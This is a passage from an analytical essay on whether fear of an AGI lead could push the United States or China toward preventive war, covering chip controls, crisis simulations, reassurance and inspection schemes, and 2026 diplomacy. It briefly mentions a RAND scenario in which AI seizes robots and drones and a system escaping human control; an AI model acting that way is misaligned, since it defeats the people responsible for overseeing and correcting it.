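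None of these commentators argued that an American AGI would be intolerable. Hu proposed answering American pressure with nuclear deterrence, which is close to Fearon's view that a country with secure nuclear forces can resist a more advanced rival. That is mildly reassuring, but the commentators were responding to a story about China being ahead, and they might have reacted very differently to one about the United States being a month away from AGI. Hu's threats also suggest that an American strike meant to stay limited could escalate.

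### Chip controls as peaceful prevention

A government can act on a preventive motive without using force. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and these controls meet one of the five tests for the motive because they target a source of Chinese growth.

The Commerce Department gave narrower reasons for the original rules, saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. But a few weeks before the department announced the rules, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described a broader aim in a speech. He said the United States had once tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips.

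This is preventive reasoning, because Sullivan wanted to stop the balance from shifting. Fear of AGI in particular seems to have spread through the government later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that important members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, which was released a month after the controls began. But Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, so the idea was not entirely absent in 2022.

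Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold China back. The day after the announcement, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Some writers outside China agree about the purpose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies in developing advanced models, one that increasingly harms other countries.

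There is a good case that the chip controls are ordinary competition. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept many technologies from the Soviet bloc, and most governments prefer not to sell potential enemies parts for their weapons. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the Chinese military was "aggressively" seeking American chips. Trump has also loosened the controls, allowing the sale of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). Two CNAS researchers say this decision threatens a key American advantage. A government would be unlikely to make that trade if it expected to lose its independence once China caught up.

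Other decisions fit the preventive interpretation better. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the original limits. It also began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their branches in other countries. These rules are hard to explain as only a ban on weapons parts, because the customers may be developing ordinary commercial models.

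On balance, the controls are evidence of a weak general preventive motive. American officials want to keep China behind and have accepted some economic costs to do it, but they have not acted as though their country's survival depended on it.

The controls are meant to ease a fear in Washington, but they could also create that fear in Beijing. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, argues that a shortage of computing power is the main constraint on Chinese labs. If Chinese leaders agreed, and expected the shortage to last, they might conclude that they could never catch up. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941. Mueller gives Japan that year as an example of a state that began a disastrous war out of desperation, and says Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly.

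The comparison is imperfect, because China can make some of its own chips and an army does not run out of chips in two years. Beijing has responded mainly by building up domestic supply, which suggests it thinks its position can still improve with time. It has told data centre operators in China to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to do the same with their tools.

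### Officials in a fictional crisis

Since real cabinet discussions are secret, exercises offer another way to study how officials might reason. RAND's "Day After AGI" series puts participants in a crisis and asks them to recommend a response to the president, with someone playing the national security adviser to lead the discussion. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which has two turns:

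1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers to be AGI, and asks for direct government support.

Participants spent much of their time discussing whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposals would give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would help the United States move faster without interfering with China's programme.

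Participants who expected such an advantage were more willing to consider options that could have destabilised relations with China in a crisis. Those who worried more about China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

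This supports Mueller's point, since people who faced the same facts chose different policies because they believed different things about AGI. However, the scenario is a poor test of how a desperate country that is behind would behave. By the second turn an American company may already have AGI, so the participants were advising a country that was probably ahead. They were all advising the American president, so the exercises also cannot show how China's leaders would react to the same news.

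Other exercises in the series are less relevant to this question. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk et al., 2026) describes ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and experts, but the crisis was a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In another RAND scenario, AI takes control of robots, drones and other physical systems. Rich Girven of RAND says the exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction.

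### The gap at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best publicly available American models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The real gap may be larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. Anthropic says China is close behind partly because of loopholes in the export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

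A small gap should make China less afraid of being left behind for good. Asia Society also argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will be able to copy whatever the leader builds, noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But these arguments are less reassuring to someone who accepts the theory of an intelligence explosion. If progress sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a lead of two to three months would equal 20 to 30 months of progress at today's speed. A small gap could also alarm Washington, which would have less time to react if China began to pull ahead.

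The gap is therefore a poor guide to what either government fears. Five kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- **Private statements about a permanent loss.** Kennedy's remarks about the Chinese bomb in 1963 were of this kind. Historians usually have to wait decades for such records, and in China's case may never get them.
- **Orders to plan an attack.** Stokes was still urging American agencies to start this work in September 2026. That suggests they had not made much progress, unless they were doing it in secret.
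- **Expensive sacrifices.** A frightened American government might ban every sale of AI chips to China, whatever Nvidia lost. A frightened Chinese government might take scarce chips away from commercial services and give them to a single AGI project.
- **Demands that a rival stop.** A call for shared safety rules is compatible with ordinary competition, but an ultimatum to shut down a training run would be much harder to explain without a fear of the result.
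- **Changes to nuclear forces that officials justify by AGI.** China has been expanding its arsenal for years, and many other concerns could explain that. An internal order to protect submarines or command networks from a rival's AGI would be far stronger evidence.

Some of these signs would be ambiguous on their own. A Chinese crash programme, for example, could reflect confidence as easily as fear. Several signs together would be stronger evidence, especially if a government gave up money or commercial progress to prepare for a rival's AGI and its leaders said in private that they could not recover from losing the race.

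## What ended past crises and what could end one over AGI

Diplomats ended the crises of 1999 and 2001 mostly with money and careful wording, such as the "humanitarian" payment of 1999 and the ambiguous letter of 2001. These methods work when both governments already want to stop and need a way to do so without appearing to back down.

Envoys, hotlines and warnings correct false information only if the other side believes them. China never accepted Pickering's account of the embassy bombing. In 1950, American leaders dismissed China's warnings over Korea as a bluff. By the Vietnam War, they had learned from this mistake, according to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*. As the two governments found clearer ways to communicate, they reached a tacit understanding that China would stay out of the war if the United States limited its own involvement.

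Neither an apology nor a hotline solves the commitment problem, because neither binds a rising power's future conduct. An apology addresses past actions, and a hotline mostly helps a government learn what its rival is doing or intends now. The understanding over Vietnam restrained both sides without a treaty, but China could have entered the war if the United States had broken it. A country that had fallen permanently behind in AGI might have no comparable way to respond to a broken agreement, unless its nuclear deterrent still worked.

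The two countries' standing arrangements are narrower still. They include a 1998 maritime safety agreement, a 2008 defence telephone link, two 2014 memoranda on military activities and encounters, and a 2019 working group on crisis communication. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, compares them to "rules of the road". They help ships and aircraft avoid accidents, but do little to help the senior leaders who would have to manage a serious crisis.

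### Current advice and its assumptions

The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials with information up to August 2026, gives the most detailed current advice. It draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. Swaine and Iain Johnston of Harvard led the American side of that work. The manual's 13 guidelines rest on the stated assumption that neither side is deliberately seeking a military conflict.

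That assumption would fail if a government had decided on preventive war. Several guidelines also depend on a weaker assumption, that both sides could live with a return to the way things were before the crisis:

| Advice | Why it normally works | Problem in a crisis over an AGI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep direct channels open and send clear signals | Misunderstanding is a large part of the danger | A clear account of the leader's progress might confirm the rival's fear |
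| Pursue limited objectives and avoid ultimatums | A limited deal can give each side what it needs | The laggard may think that only a halt would make it safe |
| Divide a large dispute into smaller ones | The hardest issue can wait | The lead may grow in the meantime |
| Escalate slowly and respond in kind | Neither side loses much by waiting | The laggard may expect an attack to stop working soon |

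Chinese participants in the simulations often wanted an early understanding on three principles: neither side should benefit at the other's expense, each should give full notice before acting, and nobody should change the situation on the ground over the long term. After a collision at sea, both governments could follow the third principle by doing nothing. In a crisis over AGI, the leading country would have to pause its research to follow it, because continuing would change the situation.

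Delay would also do more harm in a crisis over AGI. The Quincy Institute warns Americans not to treat Chinese silence as hostile, because Beijing usually answers only after its leaders have agreed on who is to blame and what outcome they want. It also advises against pushing for an early call between the presidents, which could force Xi to take a rigid position. This advice is sensible when waiting does little harm, but if AI had sped up research tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the 11 days for which China held the EP-3's crew would bring as much progress as almost four months do today.

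Swaine and his colleagues encountered something close to a preventive motive. Some Chinese participants feared that the United States would close off China's options before or during a crisis, making inaction worse than escalation. The manual calls this a "use-it-or-lose-it" logic. It tells officials to avoid threatening the other side's core interests, but an AGI lead could seem like such a threat even if the leading country never made one.

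The two governments also disagree about what crisis talks are for. American officials want procedures that stop a crisis from escalating once it has begun. Chinese officials want to discuss the American policies they think cause crises, and this disagreement has held up official talks. The manual recommends two levels of dialogue, one for broad policy and one for managing incidents. In a crisis over AGI, the Chinese side would have the better argument, because the fear would come from a policy of racing ahead, and procedures for handling incidents would not remove that fear.

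### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint, that is, convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. The simplest method is a public pledge, which relies for its credibility on the damage to America's reputation if a president broke it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would have less reason to care what foreigners thought.

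They therefore look for penalties that would still hurt a much more powerful United States. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its word. For example, the United States could place many AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with the gains from domination, and a sufficiently powerful United States could try to take them back by force.

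The more ambitious proposals would use technology to prevent an American attack or to punish one automatically:

- **Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The difficulty is proving that nobody can trick them or remove the restriction, and that the United States has no large arsenal of ordinary weapons as well.
- **Automatic degradation** would disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. A false alarm could do serious damage, and an enemy might try to cause one.
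- **Limits built into AI chips** could stop an AI system from having certain dangerous capabilities. The technology may need several more years of work, and an AI without those capabilities could still help to invent weapons.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the most extreme of these measures today. They are more hopeful about combining weaker ones, such as diplomacy, a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force, and rules that make American AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. These might be enough if the rival were unsure whether it was in danger.

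Suppose a rival thinks domination would be five times as bad as war. In the model, it attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, Washington has to persuade it that the chance of American aggression is below 20 per cent. But if it sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, it holds back unless it thinks American aggression is more than 67 per cent likely. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war, but it could suddenly become inadequate if a breakthrough removed the rival's doubts.

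### Mutual pledges and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He presents this as the reverse of MAIM, the strategy in which each threatens to sabotage the other's. The United States would also show that it was not using new AI capabilities to subjugate anyone, watch Chinese progress closely, keep its own AI from falling far behind and make American society harder to disrupt.

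A promise not to attack mainly reassures the country that is ahead. The country that is behind needs a promise that the leader will not exploit its lead, and Mazarr acknowledges that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country ever faces a sudden, comprehensive defeat. This is a plausible view of how technology spreads, but if it is right, the preventive motive would be fairly weak even without his plan. The plan would be most likely to fail in a sudden transition, which he considers unlikely.

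Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that relies even less on promises. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The aim is to ride out a dangerous period, rather than to win the race or slow it, and the strategy borrows from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

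A country that could survive its rival's lead would have less need to know what the rival intended. In the bargaining model, it would expect a smaller loss from subordination (s). The main weakness of preparing to survive a rival's lead is that a government would have to plan for weapons nobody has seen. Such preparations would also protect the United States without necessarily reassuring China, which might see measures to counter its forces as an attempt to gain an advantage. They would be more stabilising if China could do the same.

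### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller sorts the options for preventing an attack on AI development into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of the potential attacker's calculation.

**Protect and preempt** makes an attack less likely to succeed, which lowers p in the bargaining model. A government can hide, harden or duplicate its data centres, but it has to pay for most defences in advance, and protecting some targets may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. It can also strike the rival's means of attack first, but that could start the war it wanted to avoid.

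**Threaten and respond** raises the expected losses from war (d). It is cheaper for the United States and China because both already have powerful armed forces. But a threat to answer a small act of sabotage with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and a state that expects not to be identified as the attacker may not fear retaliation. A threat to damage the attacker's AI industry in return would not necessarily deter a country that was losing. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

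**Reassure and reward** makes peace more attractive, and is the only approach that deals directly with the fear of subordination. It could include joint AI development, more openness about American intentions, or even deliberately leaving American data centres vulnerable to attack. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He doubts that reassurance would be very effective between Washington and Beijing in the near term, because each would notice whatever confirmed its suspicions.

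These approaches can conflict. A government cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it could also help the recipient attack. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in resilience and in the ability to identify who carried out a covert attack, because neither gives a country much power to threaten others.

### An offer of shared benefits and inspection

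Suppose the United States is close to a decisive lead and China is considering an attack. Washington offers to share the benefits of its AI and to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The offer contains several promises, and China can check some of them much more easily than others:

| American promise | What China can check today | What it must trust after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver new medicines and computing time now | Whether they arrive | Nothing more, but the benefits may run out |
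| Share new wealth every year | The first payment | All later payments |
| Open known data centres to inspectors | How many chips they contain and, with much less certainty, what the chips are doing | That inspectors will keep their access |
| Operate no secret data centres | Some evidence from chip sales, construction and electricity use | That none will appear later |
| Never use AI to dominate China | Almost nothing | The whole promise |

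Counting chips is the most practical part of verification. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, notes that few companies make advanced chips and that large data centres are visible construction projects. It is harder to see who controls a data centre in another country, or what a given chip is computing. He suggests that a country could account for how it used most of its computing power, leaving only a small amount of "dark compute" unexplained.

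Patell and Guest point out that China would have to be confident that the American AI systems it could see were unable or unwilling to help dominate it, and that there were no dangerous systems it could not see. The technology for checking the visible systems is still immature, and ruling out hidden ones might require intrusive tracking of computing power across the United States. Washington would also worry that inspectors would learn how to build the same AI.

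Inspection would be most useful before the United States gained a decisive advantage, while China could still respond to evidence of American cheating. An agreement could try to divide the shift in power into smaller steps, with a pause and an inspection at each. In the simple bargaining model, a declining state may accept several small losses of power even if it would fight to prevent one large loss. But the pauses would themselves depend on American promises.

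The model also gives an idea of how believable the offer has to be. Take the earlier case of two nuclear powers (δ = 0.9, p = 0.5, d = 0.45 and p′ = 0), with subordination costing the laggard 0.5 per period after peace or defeat. Attacking is worth −0.175 and waiting is worth −0.35, so the laggard attacks. Now suppose the leader promises it a fifth of the stake in every later period and no subordination, and that an attack would cancel the offer. If q is the chance that the leader keeps its promise, waiting is worth:

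0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2q − 0.5(1 − q)) = −0.35 + 0.63q

The laggard keeps the peace if it thinks q is above about 28 per cent. The promise does not have to be fully believable, because war would be terrible. A larger gift today would not help, since in the model the leader already hands over the whole stake in the first period. The leader has to give the laggard some reason to expect good treatment later.

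The United States could do this by giving China something it could not take back, such as a copy of its best AI model. China could keep using the copy even if relations collapsed, so this would require little trust. It resembles the "compensation" that Fearon found in older European diplomacy. But the United States would lose much of its lead, and if it feared that China would build on the copy and pull ahead, Washington might then have the preventive motive instead.

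### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the American and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails for AI and planned a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The protocol would serve the two countries' common interest in stopping such groups, but it would not address either country's fear of the other.

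In September the United States proposed that it and China set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* called the outcome useful but not a major breakthrough. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

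Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. After the meeting, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

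| Measure | Does it address incidents? | Does it address fear of a lasting lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse (May) | Yes, those involving non-state actors | No |
| AI incident channel (September) | Yes | Only if alerts also reveal something about progress |
| Dialogue on testing (November) | Partly, by helping to find dangerous behaviour | Slightly, if it makes capabilities easier to judge |
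| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Yes, those that automated weapons might cause | No, because a human could still order domination |

The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that Bessent also described the understanding on military AI as separate from the competition between the two countries. So far, the governments have mostly tried to reduce the risk of accidents in the AI race while continuing to compete.

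Even the measures for incidents lack important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding on military AI will work.

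### When a crisis begins with an ordinary incident

The older methods could still prevent a war, because a crisis over AGI may well begin with an accident or a minor attack. Suppose a fire destroys part of an American data centre a week after investigators find Chinese malware in the local power grid. Washington might assume that Beijing had begun a campaign to stop the United States from reaching AGI. A working communication channel would let China quickly deny responsibility and share evidence. If the fire was an accident, this might be enough to stop the United States from retaliating.

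In the Quincy Institute's simulations, Chinese players did not always seem to realise how threatening it is to place cyber tools inside another country's infrastructure. The institute recommends a private "non-conversation" channel between one or two trusted people on each side, preferably former officials, who could speak frankly without committing their governments. Several former officials who had handled past crises supported the idea, but no such channel exists today.

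Ambiguous wording might also help. If China really had sabotaged a data centre, it could express regret for an "unauthorised" intrusion and offer compensation without admitting that its leaders had ordered it. The United States could then accept the payment instead of responding militarily. China would still have its reason for the sabotage, but the deal would keep a limited attack from turning into a war.

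Mazarr thinks advanced AI is more likely to cause a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or a system that escapes human control, than a single sudden shift in power. An incident channel would suit those dangers well. It could also keep one government from mistaking an AI accident in the other country for a deliberate attack.

In 2001, diplomats secured the crew's release first and left the dispute over surveillance flights for later. They could do this because a few more months of flights would not decide the balance of power. Whether the same method would work in a crisis over AGI depends on how fast the lead is growing. If it is growing slowly, settling the incident first would give the two countries time to develop inspections and hardware limits that are not yet ready. If the laggard expects to lose its ability to resist within weeks, it may refuse to discuss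 the incident unless the talks also cover the lead.
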